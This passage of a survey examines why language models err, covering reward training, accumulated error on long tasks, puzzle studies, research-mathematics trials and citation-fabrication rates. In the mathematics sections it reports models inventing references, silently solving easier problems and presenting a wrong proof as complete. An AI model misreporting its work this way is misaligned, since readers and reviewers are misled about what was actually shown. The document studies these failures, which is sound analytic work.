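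Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested part of this under controlled conditions. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. For some copies, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For others, a *reward model*, a separate model trained on human preferences, scored the whole response. The table gives their scores on tests of mathematics (MATH500), code (HumanEval) and conversation (AlpacaEval 2).

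| Training | Mathematics | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

After training on checkable mathematics, the model scored less than half as high on conversation as it did after training with the reward model. Using an automatic check on questions from many subjects raised the conversation score only to 35.1. But training on chat improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. In this study, then, the unevenness came from rewarding only what a program could check, and a broader reward removed most of it with little loss in mathematics or code. Training with the automatic check still scored slightly higher on the hardest competition problems (14.3 against 11.7) and on a second code test, MBPP (61.1 against 56.4).

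These models are small, and another language model judged the conversations, so the result may not hold for the commercial systems. The gains themselves are also in some doubt. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, accepts that the method works for mathematics and code but argues that claims of better reasoning should stay provisional until researchers use stricter controls.

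Another problem for the theory is that many elementary errors are very easy to check. A program can count the r's in a word or verify a jigsaw in an instant. Success must therefore depend on whether anyone has trained the model on the task, and not only on whether a check exists. August's report of models that learned simple jigsaws through training also suggests this.

### Small errors over many steps

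Long tasks can fail even if every step is easy. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

If a model is 99% accurate at each step, its chance of finishing without an error drops to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from this kind of calculation that improvements which look trivial on single-step tests can let models complete much longer tasks.

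The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, that failures are independent of each other, and that the model never repairs an error. Any of these assumptions can be false. Suppose a model gets every step right in 99 runs out of 100 and every step wrong in the other. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes a 100-step task 99% of the time, rather than the 37% the formula predicts. Repairing errors would also raise the success rate. On the other hand, steps can get harder as the task goes on, and an early error left in the text can cause later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, finds real results both above and below the formula's predictions.

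Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a replacement for repetitive tasks such as long addition. They start from *attention*, the part of a model that computes how much each earlier token should count towards the next one. Attention is slightly inaccurate, and on repetitive input the inaccuracies tend to push the same way, so they build up with length until a wrong token wins. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* simplifies to

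accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r c*²))

With *r* = 0.0001, this gives 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A formula that treats the steps as independent and also gives 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli's curve therefore stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, and the drop looks like a sudden collapse to someone testing the model.

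They compared the formula with the results of about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted well in almost every case, while independent steps fitted badly. The exception was plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the formula failed completely. It fitted again once the prompt imposed a fixed procedure, so the researchers suspect that Pro had been switching methods with the length of the numbers. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes both Gemini models.)

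The newest systems still have trouble with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) has models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra's score on one of the tasks was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell much less when the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. Scenes with more steps may also be harder in other ways, so accumulated error may not explain the whole drop.

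A one-step question like the car wash obviously needs some other explanation.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The argument about long tasks became public in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and stacking blocks.

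On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models, which often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero, and near that point the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for much more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

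Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. But it failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, and typically went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because larger river crossings are scarce on the web, which is similar to McCoy's explanation for ciphers.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the study had mistaken difficulty writing out long answers for a failure to reason. The Tower of Hanoi needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, and some models had stopped partway, saying the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that the river crossing puzzle has no solution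 with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the study had counted models as failing on puzzles that cannot be solved.

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Apple's revised version leaves them out. The output limit explains much less, because by his own estimate 64,000 tokens were enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first illegal move usually came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of tokens.

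The number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, so even a constant error rate would produce something like a collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |

However, a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, the number of disks would not affect where the first error falls.

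Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still failed at around eight disks. A shortage of space therefore can't explain the failure. The cause could still be either poor planning or accumulated slips, because the model had to get all 255 moves right. In river crossing, by contrast, Gemini had little trouble with three pairs, where Claude had failed, and solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size allows a simple routine, in which one pair ferries the others across in turn. The hardest version was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions. The early failure in river crossing was therefore specific to particular models, and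 the length of a puzzle is a poor guide to how hard it is.

Raju and Netrapalli then tested the Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels, to keep the models from reciting memorized solutions, and gave them an explicit rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed, following their curve for accumulated noise. They conclude that reasoning had not failed, since the task required none. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out a known procedure as reasoning, so they would read the same result as support for their own view. The two groups disagree more about what counts as reasoning than about what the models do.

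A later test suggests that the pattern persists in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sharp drops on nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They take the abruptness as a sign that a model relies on shortcuts, but Raju and Netrapalli's curve is abrupt too. Another reason for caution is that the paper lists sizes for closed models whose makers haven't published those figures.

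### What tools, longer reasoning and training can remove

| Cause | Typical error | What should remove it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letters | Miscounted letters | Code, or spelling the word out | Famous cases mostly gone |
| Rare task or answer | A cipher decoded into a likelier sentence | Code, longer reasoning | Smaller in o1-preview, not gone |
| Familiar question | The old answer to a changed riddle | Longer reasoning, training on changed questions | Common in early 2026 with reasoning off |
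| Little training on the task | Jigsaw pieces that don't fit | Training on the task | Worked on the simplest jigsaws |
| Many steps | One illegal move in a long solution | Code, a harness that checks each step | Smaller, not gone |

Code is the most complete remedy for problems that a program can solve. A short program can count letters, decode ciphers and print Tower of Hanoi solutions without favouring likelier text or becoming less accurate after 200 moves. But the model has to write the right program, and if it has mistaken a changed riddle for the original, it will write a program that solves the original.

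Longer reasoning is less dependable. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested how well models count items scattered through a passage. With reasoning, models stayed accurate at much larger counts, but accuracy fell when the count was large and the passage was long. A model that counts items one by one replaces one hard step with many easy ones, so if each of *N* steps fails with probability γ, its accuracy is roughly (1 − γ)ᴺ. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), turning reasoning on raised the number of items that two models could count by 64% and 113%, made no difference to two others, and cut the number by 40% in another, which kept recounting in groups until it ran out of room. *SyntaxBench* (2026) also found uneven results. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored above 99% on two character tasks after seeing four examples, while reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B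 worse at recognising palindromes.

Training can remove almost any single error that developers know about, which is probably why the famous errors disappear first. Whether it also removes the underlying cause probably depends on how varied the training is, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the two Alice puzzles suggest.

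## What do the mistakes look like inside expert-level work?

Research mathematics is a better guide than famous puzzles to what current models still get wrong. Mathematicians can set problems whose answers nobody has published, and a referee can usually identify the first step that fails in a wrong proof.

### Ten unpublished lemmas

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) contains ten questions that had come up in its eleven authors' own research. Most were lemmas, smaller results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. The authors had proofs of about five pages or less, which they kept encrypted until 13 February. Before then, they put the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each question's author wrote an assessment of the best answers. By these assessments, only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct or essentially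 correct.

Martin Hairer's question concerns a probability distribution from quantum field theory over random fields in three dimensions. Adding the same smooth function to every field gives a second distribution. Hairer asked whether the two are equivalent, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both. A fair die and a loaded die are equivalent if the loaded one can still land on every face, but a die numbered 1 to 6 and a die numbered 7 to 12 are not. Hairer's two distributions are like the second pair of dice, because some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other.

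Some of the models' answers began by claiming that Hairer's distribution is equivalent to a simpler one, called the free field. This would imply that the two distributions in the question are also equivalent, as the models correctly deduced. But the claim holds in two dimensions and fails in three, the case Hairer asked about. In another answer, ChatGPT cited a note on Hairer's homepage as containing a detailed proof, when the note contains only a very short sketch.

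Andrew Blumberg's question concerns objects with built-in symmetries, which topologists sort into layers called slices. He asked for a more general version of this sorting and a proven test of where in the layers an object begins. The best answers gave an essentially correct definition and test, though they sketched or garbled some details of the proof. In several other runs, the models cited nonexistent lemmas from Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, the standard authorities on slices. In one run, the model apparently made up an entire paper and credited it with the result.

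Not all the errors were as technical as these. A key theorem in answers to Shmuel Weinberger's question was false. It implied that if an infinite line slides along itself, at least one point stays where it was, and Weinberger refuted it by noting that every point moves. But the best answer to Tammy Kolda's question, about an efficient way to solve a large system of equations, was better than her own. It contained an idea she had not thought of. When she searched for the idea, she found it in an existing paper that the model had not cited.

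### Four kinds of fault

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* sorts the faults described in these post-mortems into four kinds, including fabricated citations, as in Blumberg's question, and unsupported premises, as in Hairer's.

A third mistake is silently switching to an easier problem and presenting the result as an answer to the original. Lauren Williams asked for a process that hops at random between arrangements and, in the long run, visits each one with a prescribed frequency. She ruled out writing the frequencies into the process's rules, because a standard recipe can do that for any set of frequencies. The models often used the recipe anyway. Paul Nelson's question required a single mathematical object that worked in every case, but some runs built a different object for each case. Some of those answers included a note that they solved a weaker problem.

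In the last kind of mistake, the local steps do not fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether a certain type of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed in a way that respects its geometry. The models correctly smoothed the surface near each corner but made mistakes when joining the pieces. One proof assumed that the region around each edge could be kept apart from the regions around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. In another, smoothing the corners changed the nearby edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applied. Abouzaid thought both proofs could be repaired, but only with a lot of extra computation.

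| Fault | Example | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Nonexistent lemmas about slices | Look up the reference |
| Unsupported premise | The false claim about the free field | Ask for a proof of every claim that has no source |
| Silent change of problem | A separate key for each lock | Compare what the proof shows with what the question asked |
| Local steps that do not fit | Smoothed corners that spoil the edges | Check that each step leaves the others valid |

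The four kinds don't cover everything. Weinberger's false theorem came with an argument, but the argument was wrong. Kolda's answer was correct but didn't credit its source.

### Why checking citations misses the premise

The same study tested how well software could find the first two kinds of fault. The researchers gave Hairer's, Nelson's and Blumberg's questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less capable model than the two in the original trial, and collected eight proofs, all of them incorrect.

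A program extracted 22 citations from the proofs and searched for each in an archive of papers. It matched 16 and left six for a person to check, and the researchers could not confirm that any of the six was invented. Yet when they read the proofs themselves, they found at least one unsupported premise in all eight, each one a claim that the argument depended on. In one proof, the model repeated the false claim about the free field and called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". (The phrase comes from this run and not from Hairer's post-mortem, which describes the same false claim without quoting it.)

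A citation checker examines only the listed references, so it misses claims that have none. Retrieval helps little with these claims for the same reason.

The researchers therefore built a second program, which searched for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "clearly" and asked another model whether each one stood in for a missing proof. That model confirmed five sentences, all of them real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, no such phrase marked the unsupported premise. One proof for Nelson's question, for example, used a real formula but ignored an extra term in the question, and the formula does not hold with that term. This is like applying Pythagoras' theorem to a triangle without a right angle.

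Eight proofs from one model cannot show how common these mistakes are. The researchers chose the three questions because the post-mortems had already recorded fabricated citations or unsupported premises there, and they judged the proofs by categories they had defined themselves. The lack of confirmed fabrications is also weaker evidence than it appears. The program accepted a citation if a single author's surname matched, so it passed one that gave Ravenel the wrong initials. It never checked whether a cited paper contained the claim, so it could not have found a citation that failed to support one. But the main argument doesn't depend on the sample, because a citation checker would miss a claim without a reference however rare such claims were.

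### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The first trial had no formal grading, and outsiders' answers were hard to judge. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI published its own attempts on 14 February. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company first thought at least five were probably correct and then raised this to six, but mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of the six.

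For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. The editors then gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejected. A solution rated as needing minor revisions could contain a small error only if it was so easy to fix that the referee would not have to see the correction. Before the test, the people who wrote the problems tried them on other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none solved any of the ten. The set is therefore probably harder for models than a random selection of research problems.

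Five of the 39 solutions were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19. The top two grades count as acceptable, and the systems together produced at least one acceptable solution for seven problems. The table gives each system's results, with counts of reference problems taken from the referees' flags and the editors' summaries.

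| System | Acceptable solutions | Solutions with a wrong or invented reference | Solutions with a missing reference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | 2 | 4 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | 2 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 7 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 of 10 | 2 | 3 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and Moonshot are harnesses built mainly or entirely on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because of a technical fault on problem 6. Momus uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its developers reported timeouts that corrupted parts of the run, so its low score may not be entirely due to the model.

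Two solutions illustrate the referees' complaint about meticulous routine steps and missing hard ones. Moonshot's acceptable solution to problem 9 explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was lucid and readable, but it covered easy material at length and gave the most important step one vague paragraph, which appealed to "standard arguments" and cited several major works unrelated to the claim. A reader who judged the proof by the care taken over most of its pages would have trusted it too much.

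Momus also made elementary errors. On the first page of its solution to problem 4, it stated two inequalities about the sizes of boxes in four dimensions. Doubling every length multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither can hold at every size. Physicists routinely check that both sides of a formula scale in the same way, and that check would have exposed both errors.

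Some failed solutions disclosed that they were incomplete. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 4 made real progress and stated clearly that it did not reach the main result. Moonshot's solution to problem 5 acknowledged the gap in its argument. ChatGPT's solution to the same problem was wrong but claimed to be a complete and unconditional proof.

### Where the bad references were

At least 13 of the 39 solutions had a reference that was wrong, did not support the claim or was invented. For example, ChatGPT's solution to problem 4 relied on a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had been asked to prove, which made the rest of the proof trivial. ChatGPT attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper is real, but it contains no such statement.

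Bad references were much more common in failed solutions. They appeared in 10 of the 22 solutions that the editors rejected or sent back for major revisions, and in 3 of the 17 acceptable ones. The faults in acceptable solutions tended to be minor, such as crediting the wrong author with a construction or pointing to the wrong place in the right paper. In eight of the ten failed solutions with bad references, the bad reference was at a step that the whole proof depended on. Those eight include all five of ChatGPT's failures.

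On problem 3, both ChatGPT and Moonshot rested their proofs on two lemmas that they attributed to published work, but the sources they cited do not contain them. One of Moonshot's lemmas was false, and the referees constructed a counterexample. Even a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would, if true, settle a form of an open conjecture. On problem 10, Momus used an incorrect definition of the property it was supposed to prove, and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that property in the problem's setting.

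The fault in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 was much harder to see. The problem asks whether a random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT cited a real result that guarantees a certain property for almost every starting point, but the proof needed it for every starting point, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in the exceptions. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

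The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT may have encouraged such references. It required "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement, with instructions not to return until the model had a complete proof. A model that could not prove the hardest step could therefore cite something instead. The two harnesses built on ChatGPT had two bad references each, compared with ChatGPT's seven. This suggests that their checks helped, although the numbers are small and the systems differed in other ways.

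The harnesses did no better than ChatGPT at crediting sources. All three left out a relevant work in four solutions. The worst case was problem 2, which Richard Schwartz had adapted from his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands. ProofCouncil's solution followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Moonshot's solution used the same arguments and labels, and cited two older works but not Schwartz's. The referees thought that borrowing like ProofCouncil's would probably get a human submission rejected immediately. Both solutions still counted as acceptable under the trial's rules because the mathematics was correct.

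The borrowing also makes the result weaker evidence of ability. Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, proving the original theorem, but he expected a good graduate student who knew that proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly. The three systems that succeeded all adapted his proof to the new setting, which takes skill but is much easier than finding the original proof.

### Later models

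The third batch came four months later and allowed proofs of up to 12 pages, up from 8 in the second. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own, an Anthropic harness running Claude Opus 5.5, and a new version of ProofCouncil based mainly on GPT-6 Astra. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers could earn negative scores, so a system that could not solve a problem was better off giving no answer.

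First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A harness running the open-weight model Kimi K3 was the exception to this progress, making major errors on all ten. Costs also fell. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888.

Citations improved but were still weaker than the mathematics. Referees judged them adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's, so at least 3 of Astra's correct proofs and 2 of ProofCouncil's had inadequate citations. In June, only 1 of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's 10 solutions and 3 of ProofCouncil's 9 drew no complaint about references. The two standards differ slightly, but the improvement is clear. A correct proof from a late-2026 model is still likely enough to have a citation problem that someone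 should check its sources separately.

### New proofs alongside the errors

Some of the same systems also produced original mathematics. On problem 5, where ChatGPT had confused "almost every" with "every", ProofCouncil gave a proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. The proof applied a known technique in a new way and established a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did. The human authors had needed four to five weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise, while ProofCouncil's work on the problem cost $313. ProofCouncil relies mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so similar models produced both the subtle mistake and the new proof.

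ProofCouncil's solution to problem 3 was more uneven. The problem is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality always holds, and ProofCouncil proved it for a family of values that appears to be new. After a trivial change of scale, the proof's main tool was a case of a well-known conjecture, but ProofCouncil did not recognize it as one. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to cover every probability up to 10⁻⁴⁶, as the human authors did.

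On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the results answer questions that had been open for decades, which is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat known mathematics.

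The release reveals much less about how the model fails. OpenAI published the results it considered significant. On the problems that produced nothing publishable, the model could have admitted defeat or confidently given a wrong proof. OpenAI also warned that the level of checking varies and that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, as reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without formal proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

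### What formal checking removes

A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check. The most prominent such language is Lean, a programming language with a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Mathematicians turned to such tools before language models could prove anything of interest. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

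Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and results that it has already checked. This guards against several of the faults above. An author cannot fill a gap with "standard arguments", because the code must contain the arguments. An invented lemma needs its own proof, as does a premise such as the false claim about the free field. The author must also show that a theorem's conditions hold before applying it, which would have exposed ChatGPT's confusion of "almost every" with "every". Local steps must also fit together. An author can still add an unproved claim as an assumption, but Lean can list the assumptions that a proof uses.

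Silent changes to the problem are harder to rule out. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the original question. For some questions this is difficult even in principle. Williams asked for a "nontrivial" process, and problem 9 in the second batch was to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of some numbers. Mathematicians recognise a good answer to such a question, but a formal version would have to define what counts as one.

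The written proof can also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the formal check supports the theorem but does not show that the written proof, which people will read and try to build on, is correct.

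Checking what a proof states can be far easier than understanding the proof. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, is well founded. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

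Lean does not check whether a proof credits earlier work either. ProofCouncil's solution to the Möbius band problem was mathematically acceptable, and a formal version could have passed Lean's check without mentioning Schwartz. In June, the referees found missing references in 15 of the 39 solutions, which required people who knew the literature.

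## How often do models invent citations, and how many reach print and court?

In the First Proof trials, expert referees caught bad references because they knew the literature. Most readers can judge only by the reference itself, and every part of an invented one can look right.

### Anatomy of an invented reference

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in Nature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine the parts of a reference that an AI model produced during an experiment. The reference ends with a DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher assigns to an article.

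| Part | What the reference gives | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Real researchers who have published together |
| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article, though the authors' real titles share some of these words |
| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | A real journal |
| Volume and year | 18, 2022 | A plausible pair |
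| Pages | 351–378 | Plausible for that volume |
| DOI | Begins like the journal's other DOIs | Leads to nothing |

A psychologist would recognise the names and might well expect these authors to have written this article. Someone has to look up the title or the DOI to find out that they didn't.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 faulty references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, had scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and checked each suspicious reference by hand. The 100 references came from 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it.

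| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | Nine real co-authors with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Working identifier for a different paper | 4 | A preprint number that leads to other authors' work |
| Unfilled template | 2 | An author called "Firstname Lastname" |
| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | A report on the inner workings of GPT-2, credited to "Nanda, N." |

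"Wholly invented" is a little too strong, because the avatar article names a real engineering journal. Some of the 27 mixed references point to real papers. One left out two of the paper's authors, added a false one and named the wrong conference, which is a serious error but not a fabricated citation.

Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined two kinds of fault, and argues that this is how they got past the reviewers. But Ansari sorted the references alone and gave each one both a main type and a secondary type, so the 100% figure follows from the procedure. In 29 references, the secondary fault was an identifier that belonged to another real paper. A reviewer who clicked the link would see a genuine article and might not notice that it was the wrong one.

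One of the 100 invented references had already appeared, word for word, in an early version of another paper. Ansari suggests that a model learned it from there, though an author could also have copied it.

### What controlled tests find

Researchers have measured how often models invent citations by asking for references and looking them up. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. According to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

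Later tests cover many more models. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for papers in 40 areas of computer science. A program searched for each title in academic databases and on the web, and accepted it if the closest match was at least 90% similar, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. The program did not check the authors or the year.

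| Model | References with no matching title |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| Kimi K2 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95% |

Across all 13 models, half of about 332,000 references failed the program's check. The researchers reviewed 400 of these failures by hand and confirmed 392 of them.

The prompt probably raised these rates because it required each model to return exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and no other text, including apologies or explanations. A model that could correctly cite only six suitable papers could not return just those six without breaking the instructions. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of rates in ordinary use.

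Naser tested ten models on four subjects and collected 69,557 references. The share that did not match a real work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% in GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% in the newer GPT-5-mini, but the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% in Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% in the newer Haiku 4.5. These rates apply when people ask for references. When Naser put the same questions to the models without asking for any, none of the 3,030 answers contained one.

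The two models with the lowest failure rates also gave far fewer references. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 and GPT-5-nano 3,293, while each of the other eight gave between 6,802 and 8,952. A model can lower its failure rate by citing only the works it is most likely to cite correctly, but its user then gets fewer real references too. GPT-5-mini gave 3,149 references that matched, compared with 6,023 from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose failure rate was 28.9%. Someone who is compiling a long reading list and is willing to look up every item might reasonably prefer DeepSeek.

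Rates also depend heavily on the subject. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the average across models was 29% for research on language processing and 80% for research on digital libraries. Naser found 27% for artificial intelligence and 50% for structural engineering. Models also do worse on recent work. In *GhostCite*, 28% of references dated 2000 failed, compared with nearly 99% of those dated 2025. All ten models Naser tested did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 19 percentage points overall. Chatbots are therefore most likely to get references wrong when a researcher asks for the latest work in a small field.

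### What web search changes

Turning on the online search setting made little difference to most of the models Xu and colleagues tested, although search is a form of retrieval and should reduce the number of invented references. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 21% of references without search and 22% with it, while GPT-5's failure rate rose from 43% to 59%. These figures are poor evidence about search as people use it, because the researchers reached the models through a third-party service and warn that its search setting may not have activated the companies' own tools. The setting also told the models to reason step by step, so the comparison doesn't isolate search.

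Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the companies' own search tools. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. This is much easier than suggesting papers, because the user has already named a real one.

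In total, 50.9% of the references were correct in every part. Most of the faults were omissions and slips. Of all the parts the researchers checked, such as the year, pages and DOI, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were invented. In some references, the authors, title and journal were all wrong, which suggests that the model had retrieved a different paper.

| Papers | Parts correct | References correct in every part (range across models) |
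|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 93% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82% | 43–50% |
| Published 2025–2026 | 65% | 23–39% |

The models searched for 97% of the papers and still did much worse on recent ones, so search didn't fully make up for what they didn't remember. On recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83% of the parts right, while GPT-5 got 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 55%. The quality of a company's search tool seems to matter a great deal.

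The study had no comparison without search. GPT-5 chose not to search for 49 papers and got 85% of the parts right, but 48 of those papers were highly cited, and it probably remembered them. Measuring the effect of search would require giving a current model the same open-ended requests with its own search tool on and off. Neither study did this or covered newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

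### Why the figures differ

Xu and colleagues report a rate of 51% for GPT-5, and Naser reports 11% for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family. The smaller model is unlikely to have learned the literature so much better. The two studies cover different subjects, differ in how free the models were to give a short list, and define a match differently.

Naser's program gave each reference a score out of 100:

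score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

Each part is a score out of 100 for how closely the reference matches a database record. The title score is the number of words both titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. A reference needed 80 points to count as real.

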